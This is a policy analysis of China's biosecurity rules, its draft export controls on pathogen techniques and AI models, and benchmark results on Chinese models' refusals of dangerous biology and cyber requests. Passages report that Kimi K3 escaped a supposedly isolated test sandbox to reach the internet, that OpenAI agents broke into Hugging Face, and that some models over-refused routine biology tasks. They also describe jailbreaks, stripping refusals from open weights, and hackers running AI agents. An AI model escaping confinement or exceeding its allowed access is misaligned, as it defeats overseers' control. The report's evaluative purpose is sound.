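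Screening can also detect only the dangers that a supplier's database and software cover, and staff must spend time resolving false alarms. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining screening with other controls, which in China are mainly the rules on laboratories.

### Laboratories and biotechnology research

China's rules on pathogen laboratories are much more relevant to catastrophic risk than its rules on human DNA. The State Council's regulation sorts pathogens into four classes by how infectious they are and how much they can harm individuals and groups. It also grades laboratories, sets requirements for collecting, transporting, storing and working with pathogens, and places specific controls on experiments with highly pathogenic microbes. These rules apply to Chinese universities whether or not they have a foreign partner.

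The Biosecurity Law also controls the research itself. It classes biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk by the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture or the environment. According to Mondaq, only a legal entity established in China may do high- or medium-risk work. It must obtain approval or file the project, assess the risks, and prepare plans for controlling them and for emergencies. The institution that establishes a pathogen laboratory, the institution's legal representative and the head of the laboratory are all responsible for the laboratory's biosafety.

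These requirements create several chances to stop a dangerous project. Suppose a private laboratory wants to change a virus in a way that might help it spread. If officials classify the work as high or medium risk, the laboratory must identify a responsible institution and explain how it will contain the virus. Where the law requires approval, officials can refuse it. An individual without an institution cannot legally do the work. If someone tries anyway, a supplier's records may help officials trace listed equipment or biological agents to that person.

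A permit can also make risky research easier to defend. The categories regulate gain-of-function work without banning all of it, and an institution may treat approval as proof that an experiment is worth doing. Whether the controls reduce risk depends on how officials classify projects and whether reviewers will reject a prestigious one. Song and colleagues could track the human genetic system because the ministries publish their licences. Similar figures on rejected and modified pathogen projects would be much better evidence about catastrophic risk than the number of blood-research permits.

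New technology may weaken controls based on lists. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers can now make genes and microbes that fit no existing category, while such rules change slowly. The Biosecurity Law's risk categories may help because they depend on the possible harm from an activity as well as the name of an organism. They will help only if someone recognises the danger and classifies the work accordingly.

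China has other new biomedical rules that are less relevant. A regulation in force since May 2026 requires laboratory or animal studies and an ethics review before researchers test a new medical technique on patients. It can protect a patient from an untested gene therapy, but it is not a system for controlling laboratory work on pathogens.

### The proposed ban on exporting pathogen techniques

China already controls exports of biological items with both civilian and military uses. The draft human genetic rules would require exporters to follow those controls when a human sample is on the control list. A shipment might therefore need permission under two systems for different reasons.

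The October 2026 additions to the export catalogue would go further and prohibit exporting certain pathogen techniques. National Law Review (2026) describes the entry as covering specified genetic modification of pathogens and directed gain-of-function passage (repeated culturing). These techniques would not qualify for the exemptions proposed for other biomedical technology, which would, for example, allow a company to license a gene-therapy platform abroad while keeping ownership in China.

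In answers reproduced by IT之家 (2026), MOFCOM said that pathogen technology directly affects human health and China's biosecurity. It described the export ban as a way to protect national security and build a biosecurity barrier, and as "an objective need" for protecting the health of all humanity. Unlike the official case for controlling blood samples, this explanation presents the technology itself as dangerous. It also mentions people outside China, whom a ban on exports would affect most directly.

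The ban could reduce risk if a Chinese laboratory had a dangerous method that foreign groups could not easily get elsewhere. It would reduce risk much less if the method were already described in journals or familiar to foreign scientists. Its scope would also depend on what counts as an export. The temporary registration rules mainly cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes in who owns or controls the technology. A scientist who explains a method at a conference does not clearly fit any of these, though MOFCOM can specify other situations.

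The rules could hinder some legitimate research. MOFCOM proposed easier licensing for public-health emergencies and humanitarian aid, but only for technologies classed as restricted, and the pathogen techniques would be classed as prohibited. A foreign laboratory that needed one of these techniques to study an outbreak might therefore be unable to get it from China, even in an emergency. Chinese and foreign scientists would also find it harder to check one another's work if they could not share their methods.

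The proposal contains no ban on research within China, and MOFCOM's explanation does not mention one. A laboratory in Wuhan or Harbin could continue approved work under the Biosecurity Law and the pathogen-laboratory regulation, though losing foreign partners might discourage some projects. The lack of a domestic ban is weak evidence about Beijing's wider intentions, because MOFCOM regulates trade and other agencies supervise laboratories. But a pathogen that leaked from a Chinese laboratory would threaten people nearby first, so the ministry's argument about human health gives as much reason to restrict the most dangerous experiments in China as to keep the techniques from leaving the country.

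## Tests of Chinese models for dangerous help and capability

In tests published in 2026, Chinese models refused far fewer dangerous biology questions than the most guarded American models and about as many as Western models with published weights. Some Chinese models also attempted simulated cyber attacks. If China's content rules made models more cautious in general, Chinese models should have refused more biology questions than similar foreign models. The results therefore suggest that political training does not by itself make a model careful about biology, but none of the tests isolates the effect of regulation.

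### BioTIER's prompts and results

SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, designed BioTIER to measure how often AI models wrongly answer dangerous questions or refuse harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates, who kept a prompt only if reviewers reached consensus over three rounds.

| Class | Prompts | Typical subjects | Correct response |
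|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens; evading gene synthesis screening | Refuse all general users |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General methods for engineering or passaging viruses | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | Answer everyone |

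Between April and June 2026, the team sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, with no follow-up questions. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, unless the provider's filter had blocked the request. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and a vague reply on a related topic counted as a refusal.

Average refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Marshall and colleagues give exact averages for only some of the models, but their supplementary data are enough to calculate how many dangerous prompts each model refused in at least seven of its ten runs. The table shows all eight Chinese models and some of the others.

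| Group | Model | Dangerous prompts refused, of 398 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 114 | 29% |
| Chinese | Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 106 | 27% |
| Chinese | Qwen3.7 Max (Alibaba) | 101 | 25% |
| Chinese | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76 | 19% |
| Chinese | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 74 | 19% |
| Chinese | Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 61 | 15% |
| Chinese | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 55 | 14% |
| Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5% |
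| Western open-weight | GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI) | 164 | 41% |
| Western open-weight | GPT-oss 20B (OpenAI) | 129 | 32% |
| Western open-weight | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 45 | 11% |
| Western open-weight | Mistral Large 3 | about 36 | 9% |
| Western closed | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 376 | 94% |
| Western closed | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 312 | 78% |
| Western closed | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 261 | 66% |
| Western closed | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 172 | 43% |
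| Western closed | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 45 | 11% |

The Chinese models compare badly with the newest closed American ones, but the problem looks less specific to China when Western open-weight models are the comparison. The Western open-weight models average 23%, and the Chinese models 19%. Counting each developer once, to limit the influence of OpenAI's two models, gives averages of 19% for the Western developers and 20% for the Chinese. With only three Western developers in the group, neither difference means much. The data are consistent with Chinese regulation having no effect, or a modest effect in either direction.

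Open release does not fully explain the low scores either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, refused about as rarely as Llama. Qwen3.7 Max, which refused just a quarter of the dangerous prompts, may be a Chinese example. Marshall and colleagues list it as open-weight, but it was probably available only as an online service, because Alibaba did not resume publishing the weights of its top models until Qwen 3.8.

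A developer's effort on biological safety may matter more than its country or release policy. Anthropic's strongest models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, but its older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the special protections Anthropic applies to its most capable models.

Even the best-protected models answered some dangerous prompts. Most of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them.

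An attacker can also choose the most permissive model available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and querying five more models raised the total only to 388. Stricter models from other companies therefore do little to stop an attacker as long as one permissive model remains available and is good enough.

BioTIER records whether a model answers, not how good the answer is, so a wrong protocol scores the same as a working one. The test is also only in English and leaves out long conversations and deliberate attempts to get round a refusal.

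### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A model that refused every biology question would refuse all the dangerous prompts but be useless to a medical student. *RefusalBench*, another comparison of leading models on biology, corrects for this with a statistic called Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 18 models, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Nine of the 18 gave hedged answers to dual-use questions but still partly helped, which a simple count of refusals can miss.

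The Chinese models still score poorly after this correction. Almost all of them answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so their J on that test is close to their low refusal rate on the dangerous prompts. J is at most 0.33 for GLM-5.2, compared with above 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Many refusals come from software around the model. Wintermute (2026) gave 16 combinations of model and software 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The usual cause was a filter on the provider's servers that acted before the model began to reason about the task.

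Such filters can change a model's score quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its average refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. Nearly all its refusals now came from the provider's interface, compared with none in May. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67% to 52% over the same weeks. A closed model's score therefore describes the service as it was on the test date. Published weights do not include the filter, so a Chinese developer could run a well-protected website and still release a permissive model.

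### Three evaluations of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what the model can do and what it will refuse.

For biology, CAISI used a private set of sensitive questions and graded the replies for compliance and detail but not accuracy. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and it gave more detail than the American models. GLM-5.2 was also the most cautious of the eight Chinese models in BioTIER.

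In the cyber tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how CAISI worded the request. CAISI staff wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a published jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. They then set it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none. The model would therefore rarely refuse an attacker who left out the motive.

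This may explain an apparent contradiction with a test by the safety non-profit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The article relays a TechCrunch story and does not give the number of tasks, their wording or the scoring rule. GLM-5.2 could refuse no technical tasks and still refuse some obviously dangerous questions, but the article has too little detail to confirm this.

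CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions, which matters for judging regulation. It ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without any added filter, but tested the American models with the filters that public users encounter. This fairly represents what a foreign user can obtain, but it does not show how Z.ai's registered service in China would respond. The comparison also includes no Western open-weight model.

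A determined attacker would also push GLM-5.2 harder than any of these tests did. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so CAISI's figures are a lower bound on misuse. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, 2026) found that both Chinese and American models did badly under adversarial testing. But a company can repair a closed model after someone finds a weakness.

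GLM-5.2 refuses few requests, and a lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to reduce the resulting risk. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The model is close to its American rivals on this measure, though a high score does not show that it can guide someone through an experiment.

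### Kimi K3 and the gap in cyber ability

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only cyber attacks, so it offers no evidence about biology.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
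| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Browser-engine tasks, of 41, in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

The simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

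Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores can be used to compare skill but do not show that the American services would have helped a member of the public in the same way.

According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated summary, Kimi K3 also exploited a configuration mistake during cyber tests in Britain and reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from it. The summary attributes the disclosure to Frontier Security and reports no direct harm.

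The incident is evidence that the model could find and use a gap in its confinement. It is only weak evidence that the model would try to evade human control in ordinary use, because the testers had assigned it to break into systems and had mistakenly left a route open. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the problem is not limited to models from one country. Neither incident directly tests Chinese regulation.

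UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. It then counted the months between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model with similar results.

- On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.
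- On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a mid-range closed model of about that age.

UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It based this estimate on two open models before Kimi K3's weights were released, and does not extend it to other abilities such as biology. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 performed in the range of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it was less reliable and solved none of the challenges in one long-scenario test.

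The lag gives defenders some time to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread in a form that nobody can monitor. UK AISI's testers had little trouble with refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. Price is also less of a barrier than it was. At advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

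A newer model may have narrowed the gap again. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, but also some reason to avoid alarming regulators.

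### What Chinese testers have found

Chinese institutions have looked for some of the same dangers. CAICT's July 2025 assessment of fifteen code-writing models rated two as high risk. This shows that a state-affiliated body can test for dangerous help and is willing to report bad results, though the assessment dealt with code, not pathogens.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work covers a wider range of risks. In 2025 it could not rule out that most of the models it had examined fell into an intermediate "yellow" zone for biological and chemical risk, but said firmer conclusions would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen. The February 2026 edition of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and whether they can copy themselves when computing resources are scarce. It also examines how the agent OpenClaw behaves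 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and proposes ways to reduce the dangers it identifies.

Chinese scientists therefore agree with foreign testers that the risk deserves measurement, and China already has people who could run a compulsory test. Their published work does not show that the CAC uses such results when it decides on a filing. Evidence that test results affect which models are released would be a stronger argument for the regulatory system than any score.

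### Political and biological refusals

The most direct test of whether political control spreads to biology would ask the same model both political and biology questions. Nobody appears to have published such a test with the same languages and scoring for both. The closest substitute is to combine separate tests of closely related models.

To pass the Chinese filing test, a model must refuse 95% of a set of mostly political and discriminatory questions. The Chinese models in BioTIER reliably refused between 5% and 29% of dangerous biology prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score of all 52 models. China Media Project tried a DeepSeek model on a foreign host, and it still gave a stock political answer. Models from the same company can evidently be trained to follow political rules and still answer dangerous biology questions.

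The two percentages are not directly comparable, however. Companies run the filing test mainly in Chinese and on their own questions, while outside specialists wrote BioTIER's prompts to probe for weaknesses. Language could matter a great deal. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found heavy political censorship in Chinese but little in English, Spanish or Arabic. If biological refusals followed the same pattern, BioTIER would underestimate how often models refuse users who write in Chinese. But models could also refuse less often in Chinese, because much safety training uses English examples.

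A good experiment would test the same model under eight conditions, covering every combination of political or biological questions, Chinese or English, and the company's service registered in China or its published weights. Testers could score both subjects with BioTIER's rule, which counts evasive replies as refusals and so would catch official stock answers that a simple search for "I can't help with that" would miss. If the model often refused biological questions only on the registered service, that would point to a local filter, which gives little protection abroad. If it also refused them when run from the published weights, foreigners would benefit too, at least until someone removed the refusals.

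### The laboratory trial with novices

A refusal reduces risk only if the answer would have helped. The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps is a 2026 trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt laboratory procedures relevant to virology, with or without AI models from mid-2025. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

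According to Marshall and colleagues' summary, the trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from AI. There were signs that AI helped with some individual steps and helped people get further. Most participants in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence of procedures, which made a real difference hard to detect. In an invented example with 75 people in each group, four might succeed without AI and eight with it. The success rate would be twice as high with AI, but a gap of four people could easily arise by chance.

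DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, but that figure does not measure how many users could carry out the work. Lack of manual skill, contaminated cultures and missing equipment still stop people who have good instructions. The trial is a reason to doubt claims that a 2025 chatbot without safeguards made it easy for beginners to produce biological weapons.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can now download, as equal in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably stronger than the models in the trial. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. Marshall and colleagues also report that Anthropic considered it plausible that Claude Opus 4.8 could help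 people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. This is a company's judgment about its own product, not a laboratory result, but it concerns a newer model than any the novices in the trial used.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. Experts need less help with basic technique and may gain more from advice on a specific obstacle, or may gain nothing because they already know the answer. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and participants of different skill levels would show whether refusals now prevent more people from getting a working result.

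### What the tests can show about regulation

None of these studies assigned some developers to Chinese rules and others to foreign ones. Each comparison therefore mixes regulation with other differences.

The most useful cross-country comparison available is between Chinese and Western open-weight models, because they are released in roughly the same way. But the models differ in age and size. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and GLM-5.2 from June 2026, and newer models in the same family usually refuse more requests.

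Two Chinese developers' models refused more often after China's chatbot standard took effect in November 2025, but the standard may not be the cause. DeepSeek's refusal rate rose from 5% for a model released before that date to 19% for one released after it, and Alibaba's rose from 15% for Qwen3 to 27% for Qwen3.5. The standard did not require biological refusals, and Google's average rose from about 9–12% in its 2.5 series to 45–54% in its next generation without any Chinese rule. The Chinese models also changed in size and reasoning method.

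Comparing a registered Chinese service with the same company's published weights would come closer to measuring what the rules add in China. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, made a similar comparison between Moonshot's hosted service, which had a filter, and the official weights running without one on another company's servers. But only the hosted version had step-by-step reasoning switched on, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain a difference between them. Moonshot might also filter its service for commercial reasons, even without the CAC's rules.

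The current rules require no biological tests, so these results are poor evidence about what would happen if the CAC added some. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 41% of the dangerous prompts, more than any Chinese model in BioTIER, so a developer can publish weights that are considerably more cautious than those of current Chinese models. A Chinese requirement could probably raise domestic models to that refusal rate at release, though users could still remove the refusals afterwards.

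## Open model releases and the draft export controls of October 2026

In 2026 Chinese companies published the weights of several of their most capable models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The filing rules, which cover only public services in mainland China, did not prevent this. In October MOFCOM proposed export controls that would apply to some of these models. Releases before and after the proposal are useful evidence of what regulation changes in practice, though the companies also faced other pressures in those months.

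### Adoption abroad and reported misuse

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). Within a day of its July launch, it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched front-end coding leaderboard, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. Other Chinese models have spread because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba's Qwen series is among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families. In October, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Z.ai also sells its models through Amazon's cloud.

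In August the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese government were also using DeepSeek, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used it to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. State-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, but TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may have grown for other reasons.

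TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and fairly capable and had few safeguards. A control aimed only at the largest models would therefore have missed the one hackers were using. Hackers also got some use out of closed American models. One group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese company's network, and a firm selling hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

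In the largest reported case, which began on 17 October, the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA had targeted more than 200 organisations. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as observing attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations, some of them in the nuclear and pharmaceutical sectors. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers had been active inside nine organisations' systems.

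The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. The group ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Mandarin while the agents tried several routes into a network at once. The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) during one intrusion.

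It is unclear whether the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines or paid for it as an online service. ARTEX can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, so either is possible. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have noticed the traffic and closed the account, so the case is evidence of poor monitoring. If they ran the weights themselves, nobody outside the group could have intervened.

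The case shows that AI can help a small team attack many targets quickly, but it does not show that a catastrophe was narrowly avoided. The attackers were mostly gathering information, and they might have reached some of the nine organisations without AI. ARTEX also spreads much as model weights do. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. None of these reports describes anyone using a Chinese model to make a biological weapon.

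### Why Beijing allowed the releases

Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the open releases by law or other means, so officials evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. He sees several benefits for China. Open models win goodwill and put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, and Qwen users may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Startups gain attention that helps them raise money and recruit. They also have too few advanced chips to serve every customer while training their next model, so they benefit when customers run the weights elsewhere. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

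Webster also considers what might persuade officials to intervene despite these benefits. He doubts that they fear dissidents with open models, given how closely they already monitor the internet. A cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to change their minds, especially if a Chinese model became as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. Criminals or hostile governments could then use it against Chinese systems. If attackers used a Chinese model to cause a disaster abroad, China could also face the kind of recriminations that followed Covid.

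Even then, an attacker would need more than the model. When Anthropic used Mythos to find serious flaws, it also had skilled security staff and enormous computing power. Webster asks whether any group has the skill, resources and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model. He adds that China already considered itself very vulnerable to American hacking before these models existed, so a new tool may not change officials' assessment much.

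Webster thinks that if someone used a language model to help develop a new pathogen as a proof of concept, this could also capture leaders' attention and lead to controls. But he does not assume that leaders would ban open releases. They could instead require safeguards during training, and might decide that these were sufficient for China.

Officials may also think they have time. Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI produces unexpected dangers, American companies will probably encounter them first. China could then block a coming release or copy whatever precautions had worked. This strategy depends on the Americans noticing the danger and disclosing it before a comparable Chinese model is available for download. A gap of six months leaves little room for delay in either step.

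Webster's account is an informed inference from expert conversations and official behaviour, and he had no internal documents to confirm it. It may also overstate how settled the government's position was. MOFCOM was already consulting AI and chip companies about export limits in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The government may have seemed tolerant over the summer partly because it was still writing the rule. Still, the October draft broadly fits Webster's expectations, since it singles out offensive cyber technology and leaves open release legal.

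### What Announcement 48 already requires

The list of 40 technologies was still a draft in early December, but since 16 October the announcement has required companies to register before exporting any listed technology, including exports already under way on that date. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company that sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or comes under foreign control, must identify itself and the recipient and report the export's destination, technology, intended use and expected value (MOFCOM). These requirements suit a sale to a known customer much better than a model posted online for anyone to download. The reporting form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group, according to ChinaTalk (2026).

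The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes registration, which is not a licence, as a way for the ministry to learn about exports and guard against potential risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed after a security review. The new catalogue's provision on foreign control also closes the gap this deal exposed, by letting officials treat such a purchase as a technology export. The provision protects a Chinese commercial asset and has little to do with preventing misuse of the technology.

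### What the draft would ban or license

The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 others. Akin and Colville (now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute) give the fullest accounts of the entries, which are grouped here by subject.

| AI technology | Treatment | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection | Ban | Meets technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
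| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | A leak of the data could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or public order |
| High-performance agents | Ban | Used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Systems that check for deepfakes in data crossing China's border | Ban | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Core technology of frontier models | Licence | Meets any one of three tests of size or rank |
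| Models trained on "important data" | Licence | Exceptions for small quantities and for public data |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence | Meets set benchmarks |
| Agents that plan, use tools or work together | Licence | Meet performance thresholds |
| Chip design and large computing clusters | Licence | Clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI-content detection, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages | Licence | Meet performance thresholds |

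The ban on malicious-code technology is the entry most relevant to catastrophic risk. Colville reports that its criteria include escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and self-replication, neither of which companies have to test for when they file a chatbot. The ministry, in an explanation published by Xinhua, names national infrastructure, defence and government networks as the systems at risk, probably meaning China's own. But a program that can break into a Chinese power company can probably break into a foreign one, so keeping it from spreading would protect both.

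The ban would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system or supplying it to customers in China. A criminal there, or a hacking group working for the Chinese state, could therefore still use it.

Among the other items on the list, ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on training data, cyber abilities and minority languages as mainly protecting state security. Chinese officials may not separate the two as sharply as ChinaTalk does, since it quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. A ban on exporting deepfake detectors is hard to explain as protection against a mass-casualty attack, and could deprive foreigners of a defence against AI-generated fraud.

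### The three tests for a frontier model

The core technology of a frontier model includes its weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or operation. A company would need a licence to export it if the model meets any one of these tests:

- The company used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
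- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The Straits Times wrote that the size test applies to models trained on important data, but Akin, ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal all treat model size and training on important data as separate entries.

The drafters took the first threshold, 10^26 operations, from the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it and a California law uses it now. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that amount.

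Chinese models can be very large and still fall well below that line because many use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each token. A common rule of thumb is:

*Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Alibaba's recent model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that 95 billion are active at a time. Assuming Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 operations. If every parameter were active, the result would be about 5 × 10^26, well over the threshold. Counting all the parameters therefore covers Chinese models that the American-style test would miss. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had passed 2 trillion parameters by October. Developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion and may pass 2 trillion with their next ones,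 though they could also choose to stay just below it.

The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and covers overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures. The draft names no particular ranking. Applied to Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek model, the tests give different answers:

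| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Not met, on current estimates | Not met, on current estimates |
| 2 trillion parameters | Met, with 2.8 trillion | Not met |
| Global top ten | Met in July on one coding leaderboard | Met in October if officials accept OpenRouter's usage ranking |
| Outcome | Licence needed for core technology not yet public | Depends on which ranking officials use |

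Colville thinks officials might well accept OpenRouter's usage data, because Xinhua and People's Daily already cite it to show how popular Chinese models are abroad. The usage measure would then cover a cheap model of the kind that hackers favour, which the size tests miss. But popularity is a poor guide to danger, because a model could qualify when millions of people use it to write emails, then drop out of the top ten a month later with the same abilities.

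### How far the exemptions reach

For most companies, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so foreigners could continue to copy and share the published weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot would still need a licence to export anything it has kept private, such as its training code.

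The rules would apply to new releases, but the ministry proposes an "automatic licence" for open-source AI, under which a company could report an export and proceed almost at once. This licence would cover only technologies in the licensed category, not banned ones, so a company could not lawfully use it to release a model that fell under the malicious-code entry. An important question for the final text is whether that entry could cover a general-purpose model or only a purpose-built hacking system.

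| Route abroad | Proposed treatment of a licensed model | Can the developer stop misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an API, app or website | No export control | Yes, by refusing requests or closing accounts |
| Open release of the weights | Automatic licence | Hardly, once people have downloaded them |
| Delivery of the weights to one foreign customer | Ordinary licence, unless another exemption applies | Partly, through the contract |
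| Running the model on the company's own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible | Yes |
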